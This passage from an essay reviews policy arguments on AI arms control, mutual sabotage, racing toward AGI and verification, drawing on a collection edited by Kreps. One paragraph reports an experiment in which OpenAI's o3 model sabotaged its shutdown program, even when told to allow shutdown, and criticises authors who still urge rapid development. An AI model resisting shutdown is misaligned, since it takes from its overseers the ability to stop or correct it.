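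But mutual sabotage lacks some of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile attack is unmistakable, whereas a project to dominate the world with AI could look like an effort to build a better commercial product. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter a saboteur who hopes to stay anonymous. A country losing the AI race might also welcome an exchange of attacks on AI projects, because it has less to lose. And for mutual sabotage to reassure anyone, both sides would have to leave their projects open to attack, when they would normally want to protect them. The American AI industry is large, private and full of duplicate facilities, so it would be difficult to make it vulnerable on purpose.

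In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and improving its defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI. It would help after a sabotage campaign or a sudden Chinese advance, but it would help much less if the danger came from American models.

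Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement. They argue that China is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down, and that it would cheat while the law forced American companies to comply. They also argue that verification would be almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could count. They want the United States to keep chips and other essentials from its rivals and to advance as fast as it can. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing the verification argument.

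The history supports part of Dodge and Hochberg's case. Germany evaded the limits imposed after the First World War, and the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years. But that convention had no inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, which did, the Soviet Union destroyed the banned missiles. Their own alternative also depends on enforcement, which they show has been poor. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Governments would need better ways of tracking chips under either policy.

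Their treatment of loss of control is harder to defend. They describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI is starting to protect itself, but advise building it as quickly as possible. That advice makes sense if the expected loss is small, as when *pL* is below 2 in the model above, but they do not argue that it is.

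In her own essay, Sarah Kreps also favours rapid progress towards AGI, but for the sake of stability. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are and assume the worst. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Rapid progress would shorten the period before AGI, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Rivals might even run similar simulations and come to have similar expectations about a crisis.

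Kreps is right that uncertainty matters. In the model, too, two frightened governments can race merely because they misjudge each other. But she assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, and she expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Many specialists now expect it sooner, and American companies have begun to keep their most capable models from foreign users. A government would also have reason to doubt a reassuring forecast from an AGI that its rival had trained.

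Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies under competitive pressure already neglect safety, and he expects this to do more harm as their models become more capable and governments use them for national security. OpenAI made the sort of mistake he had in mind when it missed the warning before the Hugging Face break-in. Kreps would reduce uncertainty with published tests, disclosures about models and signs of how much computing power each developer uses. None of these measures requires a race, and slower development would give governments more time to make sense of them.
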